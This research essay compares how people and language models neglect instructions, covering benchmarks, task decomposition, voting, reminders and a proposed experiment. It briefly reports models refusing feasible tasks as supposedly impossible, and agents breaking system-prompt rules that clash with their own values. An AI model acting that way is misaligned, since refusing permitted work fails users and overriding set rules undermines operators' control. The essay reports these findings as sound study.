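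Some of the failures at these extremes were missing or unfinished reports rather than omitted terms. Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes spent its whole output allowance on reasoning and produced little or no report. GPT-5.5 sometimes declined to finish, on the grounds that a coherent report couldn't contain so many required terms. Arize concludes that developers now have much less need to divide long instructions among sub-agents. That seems right for lists of keywords, but other kinds of rule are much harder to combine.

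### Seven rules can be harder than five thousand

Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, gave 15 models one to twelve rules at once, drawn from 36 kinds, such as limiting word length, writing an exact number of sentences or putting sentences in alphabetical order. GPT-5.5, the strongest model tested, followed all the rules less than half the time when given seven. Twelve of the other models fell below half with three rules or fewer.

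The number of rules is a poor measure of how much a model can handle. The same model can include thousands of required words but struggle with seven mixed rules. A required word affects only one place in the text, while a rule against using any word twice applies to every sentence and gets harder to follow with each new word.

On average, the success rate for each rule fell by about 8% of its previous value with every extra rule:

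rate with *k* rules ≈ 72% × 0.922^(*k* − 1)

With eight rules, this gives an average of 41% per rule, and models kept all eight 5.7% of the time. If every model had a 41% chance of keeping each rule, independently of the others, models would keep all eight less than 0.1% of the time. The actual figure is higher because the rates vary. For example, if one model keeps each rule 90% of the time and another 10%, their average is 50%, which predicts 0.4% for eight rules. But the first model keeps all eight 43% of the time and the second almost never does, so they average about 22%.

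Vasileva finds that a model's failures to follow different rules in the same answer are nearly independent, except when the rules depend on the same feature of the text. For example, an answer with the wrong number of sentences breaks every rule that refers to that number. An earlier version of the study also tested models on selecting objects from pictures, where failures had a correlation of 0.89. A model that misperceives a picture tends to break all the rules about it, so multiplying the success rates for each rule would underestimate how often the model follows all of them.

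Models almost always produced the right number of paragraphs when that was the only rule, but they did so only 40% of the time across the whole test. Since they could evidently carry out the instruction, neglect is a reasonable suspicion. It is a less convincing explanation for the rule against using any word twice, because models kept that rule only 47% of the time even on its own. Across the whole test, 28% of answers passed, although they earned 79% on a scale that gives partial credit. An answer that repeats only a word or two may be an imperfect attempt to follow the rule rather than neglect.

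Other failures had nothing to do with competition between rules. Refusals made up about half of GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 Pro's failures on tasks that were possible to complete. Claude Opus 4.7 rose from tenth place to second when its token limit was raised from 4,096 to 16,384. Vasileva didn't use a recall probe, though one would have revealed little.

### Planning and trying again

Vasileva also tested decomposition that only orders the work, by having three models write a plan before answering. A comparison prompt of the same length asked for no plan. Planning made no consistent difference, and with it GPT-5.5 fell below half at seven rules instead of eight. Two of the models always wrote the plan, so ignoring the instruction doesn't explain their results. One would expect this if rules compete while the model writes the answer, because a plan leaves all of them in the context window.

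More reasoning within a single context can help. In tests by Harada and colleagues, o3-mini followed all ten rules 53% of the time at its lowest reasoning setting and 78% at its highest. DeepSeek-R1's reasoning went through the rules one at a time and suggested words and headings that would satisfy them. Besides arranging the steps, a model reasoning this way can work out part of the answer and check it against a rule before giving its final answer, which a short plan may leave out.

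Retrying is another alternative to splitting. If a model succeeds on a fifth of its attempts, at least one of five independent attempts will succeed 67% of the time. In Vasileva's test, taking the best of five answers raised the success rate by up to 22 to 24 points, compared with the 51 to 54 points expected from independent attempts. The models tended to fail the same tasks each time. A separate pass to check and correct the answer raised the success rate by 11.5 points for DeepSeek V4 Pro, by 3.7 for GPT-5.5 and not at all for Claude Opus 4.7.

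### A million steps without an error

The most extreme test of separate calls uses the Towers of Hanoi. The player must move a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With *D* disks, the shortest solution takes 2ᴰ − 1 moves, which is 1,048,575 for 20 disks. When models had to write out the whole solution, they usually succeeded with up to five or six disks and failed almost every time with more.

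Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, built a system called MAKER that uses a new context for every move:

1. The software gives the model the rules of the puzzle, a strategy for solving it, the position of the disks and the previous move.
2. The model replies with the next move and the position that results from it.
3. The software discards the reply if it has the wrong format or reaches the limit of 750 tokens.
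4. It collects more replies until one answer is *k* votes ahead of every other.
5. It passes the winning position to the next call.

Let *p* be the chance that one reply is right. In the worst case, all the wrong replies agree with each other, and the chance that the vote picks the right move is

1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*) / *p*)^*k*)

For a task with *s* steps, raising this to the power *s* gives the chance of finishing without an error. If the model is right 99.9% of the time, the 20-disk puzzle works out as follows:

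| Required lead | Chance that a step goes wrong | Chance that every step is right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 vote | 1 in 1,000 | Practically zero |
| 2 votes | About 1 in 1 million | 35% |
| 3 votes | About 1 in 1 billion | 99.9% |

With a lead of three votes, GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without extended reasoning, solved the puzzle without a single error.

Voting fails if the model keeps making the same mistake, which limited the retries in Vasileva's test. Here the mistakes were mostly unrelated. In two separate runs over 10,000 randomly chosen moves, the model never got the same move wrong twice. The full puzzle had exceptions, including one move that took 18 rounds of voting. The first two votes were both wrong on fewer steps when the software discarded badly formatted replies than when it tried to repair them.

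This is strong evidence that splitting a task helps correct errors, but weak evidence about neglect. Every call contained all the rules and the full strategy, so MAKER removed the history of earlier moves but no competing rules. The formula also assumes that a model is equally accurate on every move, however many it makes in one call. Voting on single moves would therefore help even if a long context did no harm.

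The reason is that long sequences rarely match. If each call makes *m* moves, all of them must be right for its vote to count, and the expected cost grows roughly in proportion to

1 / *p*^(*m* − 1)

If a model gets each move right 99% of the time, making 100 moves per call would cost about 2.7 times as much in total as making one move per call. Making 1,000 moves per call would cost about 23,000 times as much.

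Meyerson and colleagues also gave MAKER unusual help by telling it how to divide the task. The strategy in the prompt works for any even number of disks, and a short description of the disks' position contains everything the next call needs. The researchers acknowledge that an ordinary computer program could solve the puzzle, and say they wanted to test whether models can carry out a known plan reliably. They also describe promising early tests on multiplying large numbers, in which agents propose ways to split the problem and vote on them. It is an open question whether every important problem has a workable split and whether a system can find it at a reasonable cost.

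### Errors that feed on earlier errors

Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested how well models execute a plan they are given. According to Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, the models looked up numbers in a dictionary and kept a running total. They became less accurate on each step as the task went on, and errors in the task history made later errors more likely. Larger models had the same problem, but it disappeared when the models could reason before answering.

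A new context removes the record of earlier mistakes, but an error can still carry over if it is in the information passed to the next call. Serval's own experiments show how persistent such an error can be. Qwen3-8B, a small open model with its reasoning turned off, processed a series of records and numbered each one. The instructions appeared once, at the start, and the model's answers stayed in the context. In 20 runs of 400 records, the counter never went wrong.

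Serval then raised one number in the model's history by ten. In all 20 runs, the model kept counting from the wrong number. When each later message included the true count, the model returned to the correct count within two records in all 20 runs. The model evidently relied on the number it could see instead of recounting.

Irrelevant text also disrupted the counter. Serval put a block of it before every record and tested several remedies over 200 records:

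| What came before each record | Runs with a counter error | Lines with the wrong count |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant text | 15 of 20 | 37% |
| Irrelevant text and the exact count | 0 of 20 | 0% |
| Irrelevant text and a neutral message as long as the reminder | 19 of 20 | 43% |

The neutral message rules out the extra length as the cause of the improvement. Most studies of reminders to models lack this kind of control. A single reminder after the first error was less reliable. Of the 15 runs that received one, eight recovered for at least five records, and four of those eight later went wrong again.

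Repeating the rules, by contrast, seemed to do harm. In a smaller set of runs, Serval restated all the instructions before every record. In every run, the model soon made an error in recognising repeated records, and on one machine the counter failed in six of eight runs. The model needed the current count, which the rules didn't contain.

So this addresses lost information more than neglect. The software in the experiment always had the true count, but an agent halfway through a real project may have no reliable source for what it has done. The task was also simple and the model small, so the results don't show that irrelevant text would disrupt a stronger model in the same way. They do suggest that a separate call should receive an accurate statement of where the work stands.

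### What splitting gains and loses

The rates that Harada and colleagues measured allow a rough estimate of how much separate calls could gain. Suppose a developer divides ten rules among calls, every call is as reliable as it was in their tests, and no call undoes the work of another. The last column adds a 5% chance that something goes wrong at each of the nine handoffs between ten calls:

| Model | One call, measured | Two calls of five rules | Ten calls of one rule | Ten calls with faulty handoffs |
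|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 2% | 16% | 60% | 38% |
| GPT-4o | 21% | 32% | 54% | 34% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 48% | 52% | 60% | 38% |
| o3-mini, high reasoning effort | 78% | 81% | 95% or more | 60% to 63% |

Only the first column of figures comes from an experiment. The others illustrate a trade-off. Splitting a task helps most when extra rules make a model much less reliable, but handoffs between calls can introduce errors. With faulty handoffs, ten calls still work better than one for Qwen and GPT-4o, but worse for Claude and o3-mini. This may explain why Anthropic could stop dividing work into stages in its coding system when it moved to a newer model. It may also be best to split a task into only a few parts, since two calls need only one handoff.

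When several model calls edit a single piece of writing, one call can easily undo another's work. For example, a call that adds two bullet points can put back the commas that an earlier call removed. Cookery leaflets are easier to split because the recipe, the shopping list and the warning are separate pieces of text.

Rules that apply to the whole text are the hardest to divide. If three calls each write a third of an essay and avoid using any word twice, each part can follow the rule while the essay repeats dozens of words. A developer can turn some of these rules into rules for each part, such as a limit of 100 words per part for a 300-word essay. Others need a final call that reads the assembled text and applies them together, so following one rule can again lead the model to neglect another.

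Handoffs can also leave out facts that nobody knew would matter. Suppose the sub-agent writing the recipe replaces breadcrumbs with ground almonds after another has begun the allergen warning. The warning omits nuts, although the sub-agent that wrote it followed its instructions. Passing the whole history to every sub-agent would prevent this, but it would restore the irrelevant material that a new context is meant to exclude. Information can also be lost when sub-agents return their results, so OpenDev has a detector for results that the main agent hasn't used.

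A sub-agent that never received a rule has not neglected it, even though the system as a whole still breaks the rule. Someone who sees only the finished text can't tell whether the sub-agent neglected the rule or never received it. To find the cause, a developer has to check what was in the sub-agent's context when it wrote the faulty part.

Splitting a task also costs more because separate calls often need some of the same instructions and background. MAKER needed at least three replies for each of its million moves, so it made more than three million calls, each repeating the rules and the strategy. Meyerson and colleagues kept the price down by using a small model, and the votes on a move can run at the same time. Anthropic's team of game-building agents was also far more expensive than a single agent.

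It is hard to credit a team's success to the division of labour, because a team usually makes more attempts and more checks than a single agent. In Vasileva's test, five attempts raised success by more than 20 points even though the rules were not divided. A fair comparison would give the single agent the same total budget for retries and checks. To isolate the effect of competing rules, a developer could run the same separate calls twice, once with only the relevant rules in each call and once with the full list in each.

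## Does a shared remedy show a shared bottleneck?

Saying the goal aloud helped students on the Stroop test, and repeating the rules after long reasoning helped Qwen3-32B follow them. Lists, well-timed cues and smaller tasks have also sometimes helped both people and models. Perhaps people and models neglect rules for the same reason. If so, they share a bottleneck, a limited step that causes the failure, and relieving it would remove the failure.

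The argument has three premises:

1. Similar remedies for neglect work in people and in language models.
2. A remedy works by relieving the bottleneck.
3. A common bottleneck is the best explanation for common remedies.

If all three are true, people and models probably share a bottleneck. A developer could then look up when a reminder helps people most and expect the answer to hold for a model.

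### Are the remedies really similar?

Some of the remedies have little in common between humans and language models except their names. A developer who splits a task can leave unneeded rules out of a model's context, but nobody can temporarily remove a rule from a person's memory. Restating the goal is more plausibly the same remedy in both, although the students had to recall part of the sentence, while a model is given all of it.

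Developers also borrowed many of these remedies from people. Anthropic explained its file of features by comparing an agent's sessions to engineers working in shifts, and Manus keeps a to-do list much as an office worker would. If developers mostly try human remedies, most of the remedies that work in models will be human ones, whatever makes the models fail. Split-softmax, which directly raises the system prompt's share of attention, has no human counterpart, and it did about as well as repeating the prompt.

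A defender of the argument can fairly answer that borrowing explains why developers tried a to-do list but not why it worked. However, how much a success tells us depends on how many borrowed remedies failed. Bui reported that OpenDev's general instruction to try again was a poor remedy for errors, but developers have little reason to publish the ideas they drop.

### Are the models' failures neglect?

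The first premise is about neglect, yet many studies of models measured accuracy, which a remedy can raise without reducing neglect.

*When LLMs Forget What They Believe* (Zhu and Yuan, 2026) gives the best answer to this objection by combining a compliance test with a recall probe. In each conversation, a user states a lasting rule, such as to answer in exactly three bullet points, then asks related questions without repeating it. After 3 to 12 turns, the researchers copy the conversation, give one copy the next request, and ask the other to state the rule. They can therefore test recall without reminding the copy that has to follow the rule, which is impossible with a person.

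Seven models failed 79 of 875 tests, and in 70 of the failures (89%) the model could state the rule. Gemini 3.1 Pro accounted for 47 of the failures, but the share was still 84% without that model.

These figures probably overstate neglect, because an answer also counted as a failure if it followed the rule but didn't fully address the request. The results for different kinds of rule are also hard to trust, because GPT-5.4-mini passed 98% of all the tests but its scores for the five kinds of rule average only 89%.

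Some of the models may also have been unable to comply. In a follow-up with six models and conversations of up to 50 turns, the models could always state rules about numbers, but at 50 turns they followed them only 79% of the time. All five failures involved counting something in the answer as the model wrote it, and a model that remembers a word limit but miscounts has not neglected the limit.

*Did You Forget What I Asked?* (2026) deals with inability more directly by examining 187 cases in which a model completed a second task correctly but broke a formatting rule it had kept when it had no second task. In 106 of them, the model followed the rule in the first part of its answer, then dropped or replaced it in the next. In another 44, it wrote a required ending too early and kept writing. These cases look much more like neglect than inability, since the model had already shown that it could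 follow the rule.

A model may also be unwilling to follow a rule. According to *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1 were more likely to break a rule in their system prompt if it opposed values they strongly held. A model that broke a rule for this reason would pass a recall probe, but it would be more like the food bank volunteer who thinks writing dates is a waste of time.

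Reading the failed answers may not show what caused the failures. *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026) describes a test in which the model always had the evidence it needed. DeepSeek-V4-Flash still failed 36 of 306 questions, and AI judges from two model families agreed that 16 of these were cases of drift, in which the model used an outdated value. But when the judges had to say why the model had used the wrong value, they agreed barely more often than they would by chance.

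So some models do neglect rules, and the objection doesn't defeat the first premise. But it means a remedy's success is evidence only where researchers have ruled out the other causes.

### Can a remedy identify the cause?

A reminder that repeats a word limit may strengthen the rule, move it closer to the answer, break up a run of long answers or prompt the model to count. Zhu and Yuan tried a method that places the current rule in front of each request and then checks the answer against it. Placing the rule there, without the check, recovered 62% of the lost compliance. The check can correct a miscount without strengthening the rule, so the whole method's success wouldn't identify a single bottleneck.

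One could reply that researchers can separate a remedy into its parts. Arjmandi (2026), in *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes*, tried this with two kinds of drift in an agent playing ARC-AGI-3, a set of games whose rules the player has to discover. In binding drift, the context contains both the goal and the object it concerns, but the agent loses the connection between them. In commitment drift, the goal is missing from later contexts.

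Each kind had its own repair. For binding drift, software displayed every goal next to its object at a fixed place in the prompt. For commitment drift, software stored a plan outside the model for the agent to follow. Arjmandi switched the repairs off separately and compared the agent's actions with the plan that the full system would have made:

| Repairs switched on | Steps that abandoned the plan | Steps aimed at the wrong object |
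|---|---|---|
| Both | 0% | 0% |
| Stored plan only | 0% | 0% |
| Goal display only | 100% | 0% |
| Neither | No plan to compare | No plan to compare |

This separates the two kinds less neatly than it first appears to, because without the store the agent never received the plan. It could have followed the plan only by working it out for itself, so failing to follow it was not neglect. Commitment drift is closer to forgetting, because the goal is no longer in the context.

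Binding drift is closer to neglect, but the experiment couldn't detect it. Ordinary software identified the object each action had hit and caught any wrong ones, so switching off the display didn't affect the errors. Arjmandi acknowledges this and that the agent completed no level in 52 runs. The main comparison used one game and three runs per condition, one of which produced no score.

The distinction is still useful, because when a study only records drift and then sends a reminder, the reminder could be treating either kind. Researchers can learn something from switching off a repair only if the failure can still happen in the task they use.

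### Reminders help many kinds of system

Even if similar remedies relieve a bottleneck in both people and models, the bottleneck may not be the same. Suppose office staff gradually stop wearing their identity badges, then start again after an email from their manager. They may have forgotten the rule, stopped believing it mattered or copied their colleagues. The email would probably help in each case, because a reminder can help almost any system in which a rule has lost influence.

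In models, a rule may lose influence for a reason that has no obvious counterpart in people. *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (2026) studies transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models. If a transformer spread its attention evenly, the prompt's share would shrink in inverse proportion to the length of the text. When the researchers boosted the prompt's attention scores to offset this, the forgetting disappeared or reversed. But they caution that attention weights alone are a misleading guide to influence.

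A defender can claim a shared bottleneck without claiming shared machinery. A calculator built with gears and one built with a chip both fail when an answer has more digits than they have room for. People and models might share a bottleneck in this sense if their rules compete for control of the next action and the losing rule has no effect. *Inattention and task switching performance* summarises Duncan's account of the task model in similar terms, and the rules in a language model's context share a fixed total of attention.

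This is the best reply to the objection about machinery, but it can easily become too vague to test, because some competition is likely in any system with more than one rule. To be testable, the claim has to predict which rules will compete, when, and what will stop them.

### Knowing a rule and being ready to use it

Psychologists have a more detailed account of how an instruction comes to control behaviour. *Following new task instructions* (Brass, Liefooghe and colleagues, 2017) divides the process into three phases. In the instruction phase, a person turns the words into a task model. In the implementation phase, parts of that model become highly accessible and ready to guide behaviour. In the application phase, the person applies those parts. A person could therefore state a rule correctly without having made it ready for use.

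Experimenters can detect this readiness before a person has ever used the rule. *How Does the (Re)Presentation of Instructions Influence Their Implementation?* (Longman, Liefooghe and Verbruggen, 2019) describes a task in which people learn, for example, to press the left key for X and the right key for Y. Until a signal tells them to apply these rules, they press the same key, say the left one, whichever letter appears. They still press it faster for X than for Y, even on the first trial, so the rule they are saving for later already affects what they do. Earlier studies found that this effect weakens when people have a lot to hold in mind.

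Researchers could run a similar test on a model by giving it two rules for later use, asking for one fixed answer now, and measuring whether the unused rules change the probability of that answer. If the effect also shrank as they added more rules, models would have something like an implementation phase with limited capacity. A recall probe can't reveal this, since a model can pass it by copying the rules.

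Past actions strongly affect both people and models. *The effect of performing versus preparing a task* describes patients with frontal lobe damage who could state the correct rule but kept following the previous one. It also notes that what healthy people have just done can influence their next action more than what they have prepared to do. Similarly, the models that took over from an agent that had drifted continued in the wrong direction, even though the original goal was still in the system prompt. But habit could produce this pattern in both people and models without any competition among the current rules.

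### Strong memory and weak control

If people neglect rules because they can't hold enough in mind, models should rarely do so. In *Strong Memory, Weak Control*, Karin de Langis and colleagues gave six open models from 2024 several standard tests of working memory and two tests of control. The figures for people are approximate:

| Test | People | Six models |
|---|---|---|
| Remember items while checking sums | 53% | 92–99% |
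| Remember words while judging sentences | 48% | 66–98% |
| Repeat 50 digits | 0% | 99–100% |
| Repeat 15 digits in reverse | 0% | 0–83% |
| Say whether an item matches the one three places earlier | 75% | 67–85% |
| Sort cards by a rule that changes without warning | 77% | 12–32% |

The models scored higher than people on most of the memory tests but much lower on card sorting. They also scored lower on the flanker task, which presents conflicting symbols.

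This makes it unlikely that people and models share a limit on storage. They might still share a limit on control, with both holding a rule well enough but failing to act on it, because storage may not be the main cause of neglect in people either. Bhandari and Duncan cite a 2012 study by Duncan and colleagues which suggests that neglect correlates more strongly with fluid intelligence than several standard measures of working memory capacity do. If so, neglect probably reflects more than limited storage.

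The card test is only indirect evidence about neglect, because participants aren't told which rule applies. They have to work out from feedback whether to sort by colour, shape or number, and the rule changes after 10 to 15 cards. Picking one of these at random for every card would score about 33%, so most of the models may never have found the rule. Their errors also differed from those of the frontal patients, who stuck to an old rule. The models followed the previous rule on at most 9% of cards and made other errors on at least 60%.

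People with better memory tend to have better control, but the researchers found no sign of this pattern in the models. With only six models, though, a correlation would have to exceed about .81 to be statistically significant, so they could easily have missed one.

Reasoning before answering helped much more with the flanker test than with the card test. On conflicting flanker strings, it raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B from 47% to 91% and that of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model from 64% to 98.5%. On the card test, with the instructions given to people, a reasoning version of Llama scored 14% and the ordinary version scored 31%. Qwen3-8B scored 47% with reasoning, compared with 30% for the older Qwen2-7B without it, but the gain may have come from the newer model rather than from reasoning.

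Qwen3-8B also showed what looks like neglect. The researchers added a strategy to its prompt, telling it to keep the same rule whenever the feedback was "correct", but after receiving that feedback it still generated text questioning whether the rule had changed.

These mixed results are a problem for the second premise. If a remedy's success reveals the bottleneck, the two control tests may have different bottlenecks even within one model. Or the card test may have been too long, since the models often reached their 30,000-token limit before they finished reasoning. The models were also small or old by the standards of late 2026, so current ones may do better on both tests.

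### How much a shared remedy should change our minds

Bayes' rule shows how strongly a piece of evidence should count for a shared bottleneck:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the evidence if shared / probability of the evidence if not shared)

All the probabilities below are illustrative. Suppose the odds are even that people and models share a bottleneck. Suppose a reminder would help both with probability .95 if they share one and .80 if they don't, and some more distinctive pattern would appear in both with probability .60 if they share one and .10 if they don't.

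| Evidence | If shared | If not shared | Odds multiply by | Belief moves from 50% to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A reminder helps both | .95 | .80 | 1.19 | 54% |
| A reminder does not help both | .05 | .20 | 0.25 | 20% |
| The distinctive pattern appears in both | .60 | .10 | 6 | 86% |
| The distinctive pattern does not appear in both | .40 | .90 | 0.44 | 31% |

The reminder's success barely changes our belief in a shared bottleneck, because we expected it with or without one. Its failure would change that belief more. The distinctive pattern is less likely to appear than a successful reminder, but it multiplies the odds of a shared bottleneck by six because it would seldom appear without one.

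Successes with several remedies are only partly independent evidence of a shared bottleneck, because restating a goal, rewriting a to-do list and sending a reminder all put the rule near the next decision. Five independent successes, each multiplying the odds by 1.19, would raise our belief from 50% to 70%, so five overlapping ones should raise it less.

Selective publication weakens the evidence further. Suppose a developer tries three versions of a reminder on models and people, and publishes a result if any of them helps both. If the attempts are independent, the chance of a published success is .9999 with a shared bottleneck and .992 without one. A published success would therefore raise our belief in a shared bottleneck only from 50% to 50.2%.

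The .10 in the example is also open to dispute. If fading attention could produce the distinctive pattern with probability .40, the odds would rise by only half, and our belief would reach 60%. A good pattern is therefore one that the rival explanations don't predict.

### Patterns that could tell the explanations apart

Experiments on people have produced several findings that are more specific than "reminders help". The table compares them with the evidence on models:

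| Pattern | People | Models | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unused rules | Learning an extra rule increased neglect even though nobody had to use it | Tests added rules that all applied | Untested |
| Instruction format | Regrouping the rules made no clear difference | Wording and layout can change results greatly | Probably differing |
| Age of the reminder | The benefit lasted at least 24 words | A rule's influence faded in older models, less so in newer ones | Differing in older models |
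| Cumulative benefit | Built up over four or five reminders | No matching test with rules | Untested |
| Content-free cues | Tones helped people with brain injuries | No test with a cue the model had learned to use | Untested |
| Who gains most | People with low working memory capacity | The weakest model gained the most points | Matching |

Unused rules are the most promising pattern, because a rule that never applies can't make the task any harder. The tests with up to 5,000 instructions don't help here, since the model had to follow every one of them. Zhu and Yuan found that when a user changed a rule but the software kept restating the old one, models followed the old rule in 74% of cases. Updating the reminder reduced this to zero. But the software was still telling the models to follow the old rule, so this isn't evidence that an unused rule does harm by itself.

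**Instruction format.** Qwen2-VL's accuracy on conflicting Stroop words depended heavily on how the instructions were worded. In the card test from *Strong Memory, Weak Control*, arranging the instructions under headings cut Qwen3-8B's score from 53% to 22%. Bhandari and Duncan changed only the order in which people heard the rules, and their study could have missed a modest effect. A fair comparison would give people and models the same two versions of the instructions.

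**Age of the reminder.** The students' errors stayed level for 24 words after they stated the goal, whereas Dongre and colleagues reported that drift in models tended to return after a single reminder. Zhu and Yuan found much less fading in newer models, with an average pass rate of 91% after 3 turns and 90% after 12. In the follow-up without Gemini, models kept their rules 94% of the time at 12 turns, 96% at 30 and 90% at 50. It is also hard to compare students with models, because 24 words take a person about a minute and nobody knows how many tokens that corresponds to.

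Repeating a rule in a model's context might increase its influence at first and then reduce it, as happened with Wang's repeated words. To test this, researchers could measure compliance after each of the first 20 reminders while keeping the latest reminder at a fixed distance from the answer.

Manly and colleagues told their patients in advance what the tones meant, so a fair test of content-free cues on models would first tell the model what the cue means.

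When Zhu and Yuan restated the rule in the failed conversations, Gemini recovered fully in 25 of 47, which would raise its pass rate from 62% to 82%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recovered in 9 of 12, which would raise its rate from 90% to 98%. Gemini, the weakest model, gained most, like the students with low capacity, but it also had the most room to improve. It recovered from a smaller share of its failures than any other model, whereas the weakest students almost caught up with the strongest. The similarity between models and students is therefore about as uninformative as the reminder in the Bayes example.

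Research on models could also suggest patterns to look for in people. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* reports that compliance with prohibitions fell from 73% at turn 5 to 33% at turn 16, while compliance with rules that required output stayed at 100%. The paper attributes the difference to the conversation history, where each required output leaves an example for the model to continue but obeying a prohibition leaves no such example. DeepSeek V4 Pro has shown the opposite pattern, so researchers would need to know when the difference appears in models before testing for it in people.

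### A matched experiment

An experiment on unused rules could give people and models a written version of the vehicles and books task. Each screen or message would show one vehicle or book with marks below it, and the participant would type a one-word answer. As in the original task, an exception would apply to a quarter of the items. All participants would first show that they could state the rules and follow each exception by itself.

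The researchers would divide people at random into four groups, and run each model separately under the same four conditions:

- only the rules they will use
- the same rules, plus extra rules about vehicles that never apply
- the same rules, plus extra rules about books that never apply
- the same rules, plus a passage of equal length that contains no rules

They would tell participants that the extra material won't be needed, and then compare how often each group neglects the exception for vehicles. The possible explanations predict different results:

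| Explanation | Extra vehicle rules | Extra book rules | Passage without rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Related rules compete for control | Most harm | Little harm | Little harm |
| All rules compete for control | Harm | Similar harm | Little harm |
| Longer text weakens a rule | Harm | Similar harm | Similar harm |
| The exception is too hard to carry out | No change | No change | No change |

If related rules did the most harm in both people and models, that would be the kind of distinctive match needed in the Bayes example. If people fitted the first row and models the third, they would share a remedy but not a bottleneck.

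Halfway through, each participant would receive one of three messages of equal length. One would restate the exception, one would tell the participant to review the rules without naming any, and one would be irrelevant. If related rules were competing, restating the exception should help most where the researchers had added vehicle rules. If the general message worked just as well as the restatement, the participant probably had the exception available and only failed to use it at the right moment.

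To check recall, the researchers could copy a model's conversation and question the copy, as Zhu and Yuan did. But they would have to question people at the end, after any reminder had taken effect. A separate group could answer the recall questions halfway through and then stop, which would show how many people still knew the exception by then.

In Bhandari and Duncan's study, gross failures on the exception rose from 3% of cases to 12% when the additional rules were in the same half of the task. An 80% chance of detecting a difference that large would require roughly 130 people per group, or 520 in all, if each person contributed one case. The effect of rules that never apply could well be smaller. The sample should include many people with low fluid intelligence, since gross failures are rare in others.

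The researchers would need to test many different models, because even a thousand runs of one model would reveal little about models in general. They should test each with and without reasoning, because reasoning gives a model the chance to restate the rules to itself. Strong models might make no errors on so short a task, in which case their results couldn't show which kind of extra rule does harm. The researchers could add more exceptions until a model failed about as often as people did before comparing the four conditions.
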